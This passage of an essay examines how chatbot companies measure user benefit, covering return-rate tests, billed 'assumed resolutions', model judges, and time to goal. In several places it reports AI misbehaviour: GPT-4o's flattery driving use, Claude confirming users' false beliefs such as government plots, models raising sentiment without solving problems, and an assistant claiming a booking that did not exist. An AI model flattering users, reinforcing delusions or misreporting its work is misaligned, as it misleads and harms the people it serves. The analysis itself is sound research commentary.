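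Making a chatbot more flattering is arguably a change of this kind, since flattery appeals to users immediately but they may tire of it. But a test as long as Facebook's would be hard to run on a chatbot. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a two-year test of any one of them would have far outlasted that version.

Longer tests also have statistical problems. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer does little to make the estimate of sessions per user more precise, although it normally helps with other measures. As the weeks pass, the differences between frequent and occasional users grow, which roughly cancels the benefit of the extra data. Over 31 days, the margin of error relative to the average hardly changed. A company that wants a more precise estimate of returns therefore needs to include more users rather than extend the test.

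Early results can also appear to show a trend when there is none. In an example from Kohavi and colleagues, both groups had the same product, yet a key measure started out clearly negative and improved every day for four days, as if people were getting used to a new feature. The first day's result was negative by chance, and the average drifted back to zero as more data came in.

Users who leave create another problem, which *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses as survivorship bias. Suppose a test includes 600 keen users, who open an assistant five days a week, and 400 occasional users, who open it one day a week. The average is 3.4 days. A new version annoys the occasional users so much that they all quit. The average among the remaining users is 5 days, which looks like a large improvement. If the company counts the people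 who quit as zero days each, the average drops to 3 days, and the harm is visible.

Short tests have a related weakness, because they can miss people who rarely use the product. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the results then mostly describe very active users. A one-week test of a chatbot would include nearly everyone who uses it daily but miss many who open it once a month, and people who dislike flattery could well be more common among the monthly users.

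The effects of a bad experience can also outlast the test. Kohavi and colleagues describe another bug at Microsoft whose effects on users had not fully worn off after three months. A company that measured users only during the experiment would underestimate the damage. If it then used the same people in its next test, it might blame some of that damage on the new change.

A more basic limitation is that even a long test of returns doesn't measure benefit. The typical problem Sigerson and colleagues consider is predicting how a change will affect the number of daily users six months later, and they note that chatbot companies may face a similar problem. Even a perfect prediction would not show whether people will be glad they came back. If use is habit-forming, as in the smartphone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a longer test also gives the habit more time to grow. When YouTube tested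 more varied recommendations for over four months, the increase in daily viewers kept growing. People may have kept discovering videos they valued, or watching may have become more of a habit.

Short-term use can also stop predicting long-term use when companies try to increase it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification every seventh day, more people will be active on day 7, but they won't necessarily be more likely to stay. A companion app could raise its next-day return rate in the same way by sending messages from its characters.

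GPT-4o's later history suggests that a longer test might not have caught the flattery. HH was the most flattering version, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that more than one recent update had been too sycophantic, including the one that replaced HH. People still kept returning to the model, which was credited with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. When OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers.

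OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, citing declining traffic, but the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. That month, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. The suits are allegations, and some of GPT-4o's popularity surely came from real improvements. One user told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide. In a year-long test of return rates, he would have counted as a success, and so would anyone who came back every day because the model kept confirming a delusion.

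## Is task resolution a better measure, and how can it be observed?

Task resolution measures whether the user got what they came for, regardless of whether it took two minutes or forty. Return rates leave this out. The two people with the insurance claim now get different scores, because one left with a usable letter and the other didn't. An assistant also isn't penalized for finishing a task in fewer turns, whereas XiaoIce's task skills tended to lower its score.

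Task resolution is hard to observe because logs don't record whether users got what they came for. A company can ask the user, check a result outside the conversation, assume success if the user says nothing more, or have an AI model judge the transcript.

### Asking the user or checking the result

Asking users whether they completed a task works well in a study. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) gave 60 people five small search tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding the color of a celebrity's hair. After each task, participants said whether they had completed it and rated their satisfaction out of 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 194 of 274 tasks.

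In everyday use, companies mostly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which many people never press. Button presses may also overstate satisfaction. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, compared a week of button presses on Microsoft's Bing Copilot with the praise and complaints in users' messages. People gave more of their positive feedback through the buttons and more of their negative feedback in writing.

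The answer also depends on when the company asks. The man whose letter cites a nonexistent clause might give it a thumbs up, then find the error ten minutes later when he checks his policy. Even the woman with the good letter won't know for weeks whether the insurer will pay.

Some tasks have an outside result that can be checked and doesn't depend on anyone's mood. A programming assistant can run the tests, and a travel assistant can look for the booking in the airline's system. These checks can miss failures, since code can pass every test and still contain a bug, and a booking can be for the wrong date. They are still probably the best evidence of resolution where they are available. Many requests have no such check, such as a request to explain compound interest, where no outside record shows whether the user understood.

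### What silence means

A user's silence is the easiest evidence to collect, since every conversation eventually ends in it. Search companies used to assume that silence meant the results were poor. If someone searched and then neither clicked on a result nor searched again, the company called this abandonment.

In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda pointed out that a person who looks up the weather in New York may read it on the results page and put the phone away. They called this good abandonment, as opposed to bad abandonment, where the person gives up. To estimate how common it was, they sampled searches from Google's logs after which the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

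They first judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. In the US, they judged "yes" or "maybe" for 54.8% of abandoned searches on phones and 31.8% on PCs. These are upper limits, because Google's actual page may not have contained the answer. They then checked the actual pages. Williams and colleagues report the resulting 2009 estimates of likely good abandonment in the US as 36% on mobile and 14.3% on desktop.

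A search that ended without a click was therefore about two and a half times as likely to be a success on a phone as on a PC. Li and colleagues suggest that phone users asked simpler questions, partly because opening web pages on a phone was so slow in 2008. They also admit that they were guessing what people wanted. One of them had searched for "iupui" while watching a basketball game, just to learn which university the letters stood for. He found the answer on the results page and stopped there. If he had seen that query in the logs, he would have assumed that the person wanted the university's website and counted the search as a failure.

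Williams and colleagues tried to tell good abandonment from bad by what people did on the screen, such as how much they swiped and how long an answer stayed visible. Their model was right 75% of the time. People who swiped more tended to be slightly less satisfied, but time spent on the results page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016), Khabsa, Crook and colleagues built a similar correction into a measure of search success and tried it in an A/B test with millions of users, where it made a significant difference to the measure.

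Task resolution is harder to observe in chat than in search. A satisfied searcher often clicks on a result, but a chat user may read the reply and close the window whether satisfied or not.

Suppose a customer-service assistant handles 1,000 chats. In 300 of them, the customer asks for a human. In the other 700, the customer stops replying, 490 times because the assistant solved the problem and 210 times because the customer gave up. If the company counts a chat as resolved whenever the customer stops replying, it will report a resolution rate of 70%, even though 210 of those 700 chats (30%) were not resolved.

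Now suppose the company makes it harder to reach a human, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have asked for one give up instead. The reported rate rises to 80% because the company counts those customers as successes. The assistant still solves only 490 problems, so 39% of the reported successes (310 of 800) are now wrong.

### Paying for silence

Some businesses pay their suppliers for each task resolved. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 per resolution for its customer-service assistant, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page of Intercom's documentation, defines a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Sher states that assumed resolutions include frustrated customers who just leave, and that Intercom charges for these. Intercom does not charge if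 Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human.

Other rules make the definition stricter. Replying to a greeting doesn't count, and neither does a chat that ends with Fin waiting for the customer to answer a question. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. That excludes some cases where the customer had given up, but the rule includes nothing about customers who start a new chat or phone instead.

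One rule is harder to defend. A business can set Fin to collect information from customers who ask for a human. If such a customer then goes quiet, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. (Elsewhere on the same page, Sher says that there is no charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point.)

Intercom also doesn't use some evidence from outside the conversation. When Fin recommends running shoes and the shopper browses them without complaint, Intercom counts that as a resolution whether or not the shopper buys any.

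Intercom counts a chat as resolved by its AI agent, Fin, even if a human colleague joins after Fin has answered, unless the user asks for further help. An Intercom customer posting as bosbeest objected in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that staff would have no reason to contact the user again except to solve the problem. Intercom replied that it had misspoken at an event when it said such chats wouldn't count as resolutions. The objection seems right to me, since a colleague's decision to step in is better evidence of whether the problem was solved than the user's silence.

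Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* describes separate figures for confirmed and assumed resolutions, so businesses can see how much of their resolution rate is assumed. The "abandoned" category covers only customers who leave before Fin gives an answer, so most of what search researchers would call bad abandonment is counted as "assumed resolved". A business could call fifty of the customers in that group and ask whether their problem was solved.

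Intercom's competitor Zendesk adds a check. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, its standard messaging assistant is credited with a resolution after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI evaluation finds that its response was relevant. In the advanced version, a language model reads the conversation to verify that the assistant resolved the request, by default two hours after the first message. Some automatic replies still count as resolutions after 72 hours without a response from the customer or staff. Zendesk also treats one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions, so if a customer abandons the chat and then sends an email, the chat may still be counted as resolved.

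### Having a model read the transcript

In the Reuters article *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, Dastin (2025) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, focuses his team on SSR, the rate of successful sessions. Suleyman called time spent a crude proxy from an era when companies got less feedback. He said Microsoft can now "extract the sentiment" from anonymized logs, which an AI model does to help determine the SSR. He said the SSR had risen dramatically in four months and "that's what we optimize for", but declined to say what the rate was.

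Aiming for successful sessions is clearly better than aiming for long ones, but a user's sentiment doesn't reliably show whether a session succeeded. Lin and colleagues note that analyzing sentiment is not the same as estimating satisfaction. Satisfaction also differs from resolution, since a person can be delighted with a wrong answer or annoyed by a correct one. Optimizing for sentiment adds another risk, because a model can learn to improve sentiment without solving more problems, as the GPT-4o update suggests.

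Microsoft hasn't published how it calculates SSR, but Lin and colleagues describe a related method in detail. It is called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics) and has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each, it lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these lists into a rubric with ten signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and ten signs of dissatisfaction, such as negative feedback.
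3. GPT-4 reads a new conversation and decides which signs it contains. It scores each one from 1 to 10 by how much it is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction, and gives absent signs a zero.

The conversation's score is the sum of the satisfaction scores minus the sum of the dissatisfaction scores. If a user thanks the assistant (8) and asks a curious follow-up question (5) but corrects a mistake (7), the conversation scores 8 + 5 − 7 = +6.

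SPUR learned its rubric for Bing Copilot from about 400 conversations, then correctly predicted whether users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down about 77% of the time. Its weighted F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, was 75.4 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 68.3 when it judged satisfaction without a rubric, and a simple statistical model based on the text scored 73.3. Since SPUR scored only about two points higher than the simple model, the rubric's main advantage over that model may be that it provides reasons for its predictions.

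A rubric also doesn't transfer well between products. On three sets of task-oriented conversations, rubrics learned from those conversations scored 9% to 21% higher than the one learned from Copilot. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) retested SPUR on the same three sets with "neutral" as a third possible label. Nine of its twelve SPUR scores are below 50 out of 100. The test is a little unfair because SPUR was built to choose between two labels, but real users are often neither pleased nor displeased.

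SPUR was trained on thumbs ratings from people who chose to rate a conversation, so it predicts whether such users would approve, which can differ from whether their task was resolved. If a user approves of a letter that cites the wrong clause, a thumbs up is the correct prediction despite the error.

### Claude's assessment of Claude

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model, Claude, about success more directly. They had it assess whether it had successfully completed the task in each of a million conversations from the chat app Claude.ai and a million exchanges from the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software.

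| | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 67% |
| Personal life management, on Claude.ai | 78% |
| Software development, on Claude.ai | 61% |
| API exchanges | 49% |

Appel and colleagues suggest that success may be more common on Claude.ai because people there can clarify and correct. That would favor longer conversations. But the API data consist of single requests and replies, some taken from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude may have classified some tasks as unfinished because the end wasn't in the data.

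The gap between software and personal tasks may also reflect how visible their failures are. Software tasks may well be harder, as the report says, but their failures are also easier to see because programmers paste error messages back into the chat. A person who abandons a meal plan after two days probably doesn't report it. Suppose both kinds of task succeed 60% of the time, and the judge recognizes every success. If it also detects 90% of the failures in software but only half of those in personal tasks, the measured success rates will be 64% and 80%. With these invented numbers, the gap is about as large as the one in the table, even though the actual success rates are equal.

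Appel and colleagues compared Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and found that a simple question worked better than an elaborate one. They claim only "directional accuracy" for the measure, meaning that it should usually show which of two groups of tasks succeeds more often, but not the exact rates. That claim is reasonable when the judge makes similar mistakes in both groups, but in the invented example the mistakes differ between them.

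Anthropic (2026) continued this work in *Learning curves*, published in March and based on conversations from February. According to the trade publication PPC Land, people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even after adjusting for the task, model, country and type of use. This could mean that people learn to use Claude well, or that people for whom it worked badly stopped using it.

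Evidence from another assistant favors the second explanation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users over six months of 2024. Heavy users completed more tasks than light users, but the two groups already behaved differently early on. Individuals' completion rates rose by at most 2% over time, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

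### Do the judges agree with people?

Hicke and Tomlinson also checked the model they used as a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Two people read a sample of chats from the public WildChat collection and decided whether the user's main task had been completed. They agreed on 62% of the chats, while the model's labels matched one person's on 52% and the other's on 39%. The researchers had deliberately included many chats with rare labels in the sample. They estimate that in a typical mix, the model's labels would match the two people's 72% and 81% of the time.

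When the model labeled a chat "incomplete", it was usually because the user had no concrete task and had perhaps typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat their completion rate as a measure of how concrete people's requests are. If Claude's judgments have the same weakness, experienced users could score higher just because their requests are more concrete.

Model judges do much better when the task is well defined. *iPrefBench* (2026), *PAUSE* (2026) and *ATOD* (2026), all benchmarks for assistants that carry out tasks, compare a model's judgments with people's. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) makes the same comparison on the vaguer question of which of two conversations the user would find more satisfying.

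| Study | What the model judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Task success, using explicit criteria | 97% |
| *ATOD* | Changes in the status of a goal | 94% |
| *ATOD* | Whether the assistant's initiative was beneficial | 82% |
| *PAUSE* | Task completion, judged by GPT-5-mini | 77–80% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Which conversation was more satisfying | 59% |

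The percentages aren't strictly comparable. For example, the last study allowed ties, and *ATOD*'s comparison used a single author for the human judgments. But the order makes sense, because a model can more easily check a list of criteria against a record of what the assistant did than guess what somebody wanted. People have trouble guessing this too. In the study of satisfaction, two human readers agreed with each other only 47% of the time, less often than they agreed with the models.

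Even 97% agreement shows only that the model reads a record much as an outside person does, and both can miss a failure that the record doesn't contain. If the man with the insurance letter had never checked his policy, the transcript would show a clear request, a fluent letter and a thank-you, and a careful human reader would probably call it a success.

*PAUSE* found a related weakness in GPT-5-mini, which tended to judge an assistant by the transcript alone instead of comparing the transcript with the reference solution provided. Such a judge could accept an assistant's report that it had booked a flight when no booking existed. Stronger models agreed with people more often, so this problem should partly shrink as judges improve, although even a better judge can't check an answer against a policy that isn't in the chat.

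In its June report, Anthropic (2026) says it previously lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside user sessions, and presents first results from a user survey launched in April.

### Pleased and wrong

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about trusting the user instead of a fallible judge, even though users at least know what they wanted. It examines conversations in which Claude might have "disempowered" someone by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values.

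The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows whether someone's beliefs or actions changed for the worse, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for this. For example, they looked for Claude confirming a user's belief in a government plot, or writing every message in a user's courtship. They found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). They found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

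Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The researchers then looked at conversations that contained signs of actual harm. Where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings were again above average. Some of these users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and in the December data some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments, ratings were well below average. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from a person who had sent an AI-written message, and users who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up.

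Users can report harm they have noticed, but a measure based on their approval can miss false beliefs, because someone who believes a falsehood doesn't know it is false. Their approval is sincere, and it is highest when a company is most likely to ask for it.

The study doesn't show that users generally prefer harmful replies. People choose which conversations to rate, the rating applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier is also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

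Training on preferences doesn't clearly solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. They then selected among the replies using scores from a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

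### Resolved tasks that harm and tasks that never end

A company could combine these methods and count a task as resolved only if the user is satisfied, a model judge agrees and an outside check passes. Even then, a resolved task can leave someone worse off, because resolution is judged against the goal they arrived with, while user benefit depends on goals they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone asks for a harsh message to their sister, approves it and sends it. The message says what they asked for, but the sister stops speaking to them. A student can likewise get a finished essay but miss the practice of writing it.

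Many conversations don't start with a goal that anyone could check. Someone exploring a career change may not know what they want until the sixth turn, and the best outcome might be that they drop the idea. In open-ended writing, the author decides when a poem is finished, so a tenth revision could mean that the earlier drafts failed or that the author enjoys the work. Appel and colleagues also found more than one task in about 9% of Claude.ai conversations. If an assistant solves two problems out of three, a single label for the whole conversation loses information about the individual results.

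Task resolution is least suited to measuring companionship. A person who opens a companion app for company gets it every time, so the resolution rate is 100% whether the habit is a comfort or something they wish they could stop. Practical questions can present the same problem. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as severe reliance, people consulted Claude dozens or even hundreds of times, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". These questions are easy to answer, and an assistant that answered every one would have resolved them all.

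## Is a shorter time to the goal a better measure?

Task resolution counts a letter that took two minutes the same as one that took forty. Time to goal distinguishes them by measuring the time or number of turns from the first request until the task is resolved.

Time to goal can be shorter or longer than the conversation. If the woman with the good letter had it after fifteen minutes and then spent twenty-five asking about holidays, her conversation lasted forty minutes but her time to goal was fifteen. The man with the faulty letter also talked for forty minutes, but he still had no usable letter when he came back the next day, so the time between the two conversations counts too. If he never gets a usable letter, he has no time to goal, and the company has to decide how to count him. The company also has to know when a task is resolved, and if it gets that wrong, the measured time will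 be wrong too.

### Timing web searches

In *Evaluating Web Search Using Task Completion Time* (2009), Xu and Mease tested whether people are more satisfied when they finish sooner. They asked 150 paid participants to describe something they had recently struggled to find online, such as which Washington State governor of the past hundred years had served the shortest term. They kept 100 of these tasks and randomly assigned 200 other people to one of two search algorithms. Algorithm A was moderately better than algorithm B by a standard measure of result quality. The 176 people who took part timed themselves with start and stop buttons, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Nearly 30 people attempted each task with each algorithm.

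People tended to be less satisfied when searches took longer. The correlation was −0.42 across all 5,756 attempts and about −0.85 when the researchers compared the average time and satisfaction for each task. But hard tasks are both slow and annoying, so these figures partly reflect task difficulty rather than the quality of the search engine. Xu and Mease therefore also compared the same task across the two algorithms. Where B took longer than A, people tended to be less satisfied with B (a correlation of −0.44). This third figure is the most relevant, and it is fairly encouraging for time as a measure.

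Tasks also took less time with the better algorithm. The same person would take about 17% longer on the same task with B (95% confidence interval 4% to 33%), or roughly three and a half minutes instead of three.

The interval is wide because people differ so much in speed. Completion times differed slightly more, on average, between two people doing the same task than between two tasks done by the same person. Xu and Mease recommend having everyone use both algorithms, on different tasks. They calculate that this would have cut the margin of error by 73%, and that getting the same precision with separate groups would take more than ten times as many people. A chat company could likewise have each person use two versions of an assistant, on different tasks.

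These tasks all had a definite answer, and someone else had chosen them. A person browsing for a holiday in Portugal has no definite answer to reach, and a better assistant might keep them browsing longer by finding more places worth considering. Xu and Mease acknowledge that better search could lengthen some tasks, so they checked how task time was related to satisfaction before using it as a measure.

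The times recorded in the study also did not distinguish success from giving up. Participants were told to stop when they believed they had found the answer or when they thought a typical user would give up, so someone who gave up after two minutes got the same time as someone who succeeded in two minutes.

### People who quit

Suppose 100 people bring the same task to each of two assistants. With assistant A, 90 people finish, in 12 minutes on average, and 10 quit. With assistant B, 50 finish, in 5 minutes on average, and 50 quit. A company that averages only the times of people who finished will conclude that B is more than twice as fast. But B's average may be lower because everyone who needed more time quit and was left out of it.

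The fix is to measure the share of all 100 people who have finished by each minute, counting those who quit as unfinished. The table uses one set of finishing times that fits the averages.

| Time since first request | Finished with A | Finished with B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10% | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 40% | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 65% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 85% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 50% |

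B is ahead for the first ten minutes, which may matter to someone in a hurry. A then overtakes B and stays ahead. By minute 18, 80% of people have finished with A, while the share with B never rises above 50%.

Standard statistical software can mishandle users who quit before reaching their goal. Researchers who study how long patients survive usually drop people from the calculation when they leave the study, assuming they would have fared like those who stayed. Suppose 30 people finish with B at minute 3, 50 quit at minute 4, and the other 20 finish at minute 8. The method would then estimate that everyone would have finished by minute 8. The assumption is reasonable for a patient who moves to another city or a user who is still working when the data end, but not for people who quit because the assistant was failing them.

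A company that wants a single number can set a cap and count everyone who quits or takes longer as having taken exactly that long. With a 30-minute cap, A averages 13.8 minutes and B 17.5, so A does better. With a 15-minute cap, A averages 11.1 and B 10.0, so B does better. Choosing the cap means judging how bad it is to fail, and that choice can decide the result. Showing the whole table avoids hiding that judgment in an average.

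### Success minus costs

Researchers who built telephone systems in the 1990s faced the same trade-off between success and speed. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed letting users' own ratings decide how much each should count. Their score is:

Performance = *α* · N(*κ*) − [*w*₁ · N(*c*₁) + *w*₂ · N(*c*₂) + …]

Here *κ* is task success, or how often the system and the caller exchanged the right information, corrected for matches expected by chance. Each *c* is a cost, such as the minutes taken, the number of utterances, or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. N converts each figure into standard deviations above or below the average, so that success and the costs are on the same scale. The weights *α* and *w* come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings from success and the costs.

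Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train timetable systems. System A asks callers to confirm each detail ("Do you want to leave from Trento?"). System B includes what it has understood in its next question and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong.

| Average per call | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (*κ*) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
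| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction (ratings ran from 1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |

In the regression, success has a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances have a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances drops out of the regression, partly because it is highly correlated with the number of repairs (0.91). System A is 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above average on repairs, so its score is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. System B scores +0.44, but the difference is just short of statistical significance.

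The system that gets more details wrong therefore scores higher under this method, because the invented callers disliked repairs more than they disliked errors. System A would score higher if success had a weight above about 2.2 instead of 0.40. Callers who rate the system as they hang up may not yet know that they have the wrong train. If they rated it the next morning, after finding out, the weights might be very different. PARADISE makes the trade-off explicit, which improves on looking at turns alone, but any flaws in the satisfaction ratings also affect its results.

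PARADISE also needs a list of the details that a successful call must convey. The example train inquiry has four, but a conversation about whether to change careers has no such list. Walker and colleagues note that their measure of success doesn't give more credit for suggesting an express train than a slow one, and they warn against applying the weights to other tasks. According to the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, PARADISE still serves as a baseline, but researchers use it much less in practice because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

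Microsoft's search engineers took a different approach, in which more time isn't always worse. *Beyond Success Rate* (Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues, 2017) represents a search session as a timeline of actions and the time spent on each. It classes each action as good or bad for the user and adds up the effects to get the session's "utility". For example, two minutes on a useful page might raise the total, while quickly leaving a useless one might lower it. In sessions from Bing's logs, utility matched satisfaction assessments better than a simple success rate did. Bing adopted it as the top-level measure for the thousands of A/B tests it ran each year.

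This approach suits people who are exploring, because a long session scores well if its steps are good. A chat company could score a new question as positive and a correction as negative. But an hour of flattery would also score well, so the method still needs a way to identify which steps users would endorse later.

### Training for the whole conversation

A score for a whole conversation can also serve as a training target. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that models usually learn to make each reply look good by itself, so they guess what the user wants instead of asking. CollabLLM's reward is close in spirit to PARADISE:

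Reward = task success − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1. To score a single reply, the researchers have a language model play the user for the next few turns and then apply the reward to the resulting conversation. A clarifying question can therefore earn credit for the correct answer that follows it.

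The researchers then had 201 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk write a document, such as a blog post or personal statement, with one of three assistants: the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the model after CollabLLM training. Compared with the original model, the trained one increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People using it also spent 15.6% less time than those using the version instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Whether asking questions saves time may therefore depend on how useful the questions are.

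Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, even if they had a good draft after four, so the time saved isn't quite a reduction in time to the goal. The participants also rated the quality of their own documents, so the result doesn't show whether a reader would have preferred them.

The interactivity score may also bring engagement back into the reward. In simulated document editing, one version of the training raised interactivity from 46 to 92 out of 100, while similarity to the target article rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. Some of that interactivity surely helped people work out what they wanted to write. But a company that aims to benefit users would want to know how much of the extra satisfaction remained when the interactivity term was removed from the reward.

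A small study suggests that time to goal could miss a lot. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people worked on tasks with three versions of a model. Two trained versions needed significantly fewer steps than the original, but participants rated one of them much higher. That version's training had also rewarded emotional qualities, and participants called the other one efficient but cold. Time to goal would have scored the two about equally. It is less clear that the higher ratings reflect a benefit, since the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues made people want AI companionship more without making them measurably better off.

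### Harder tasks and a longer average

People bring harder tasks to a better assistant, which can make it look slower. Suppose 90% of an assistant's tasks are easy ones that take 2 minutes and 10% are hard ones that take 30, for an average of 4.8 minutes. A new version cuts easy tasks to 1.5 minutes and hard ones to 12, and people respond by bringing more hard tasks, until half of all tasks are hard. The average rises to 6.75 minutes, even though both kinds of task now take less time. With the old mix of tasks, the average would have fallen to 2.55 minutes.

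The mix of tasks can change within months. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, as people shifted towards having the programming agent do whole jobs such as deploying software or analyzing data. Average times from the start and end of that period would come from different mixes of tasks.

The safest solution is to choose the tasks before deciding who gets which assistant. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The tasks took two hours on average. Most programmers who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor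 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated a 20% reduction. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

This is a serious problem for any company that plans to measure speed by asking users, because these experts were estimating the effect on work they did every day and still got the direction wrong. For the same reason, Xu and Mease's buttons are better than a survey question, although Becker and colleagues still relied on programmers to report how long each task took.

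The 19% describes the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported results from a second trial in February, with newer tools and more people.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown the largest savings.

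Programmers in the trial also left tasks unfinished. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks would have been slow, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it was, just as leaving out the 50 people who quit makes assistant B look better.

### Whose time, and what it is worth

METR's programmers also had trouble saying how long a task took when they worked on something else while an agent ran. An overnight job might take six hours of clock time but perhaps ten minutes of the user's attention. Clock time can matter more to someone who needs the result by morning, and attention to someone paying for a programmer's day. A company that reports only one of these figures could make an assistant look better just by shifting time to the other.

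Slow replies from the model also increase the time to the goal, even when the user needs no extra turns. Counting turns instead of minutes excludes these delays, but then a reply that takes ten minutes counts the same as one that takes two seconds.

*Worth the Wait* studied the effects of delay but could not directly measure time to goal, since its site recorded votes and follow-up questions, not whether visitors got what they came for. It found that slow replies discourage follow-up questions, so a delay can shorten a conversation while leaving the task unfinished. It also found that people can prefer an answer that arrives more slowly. To save money, the site sometimes showed a stored answer almost at once instead of generating a new one that appeared on screen as the model wrote it. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear and 29% when it came from storage.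 Visitors were also less likely to call the instant version complete and more likely to call it incorrect.

The typical stored answer appeared in 0.3 seconds and the typical new one in 4.3 seconds. Saving four seconds hardly affects the time it takes to write an appeal letter, but appearing that much sooner roughly halved an answer's chance of winning the vote. A company that used votes like these to set the weights in a score like PARADISE might conclude that speed is bad for people.

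Time saved can also be worth less than it seems. In a note from May, METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now completes eight a day along with the four documents. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two, because the engineer chose to do the extra code changes only once they took less time.

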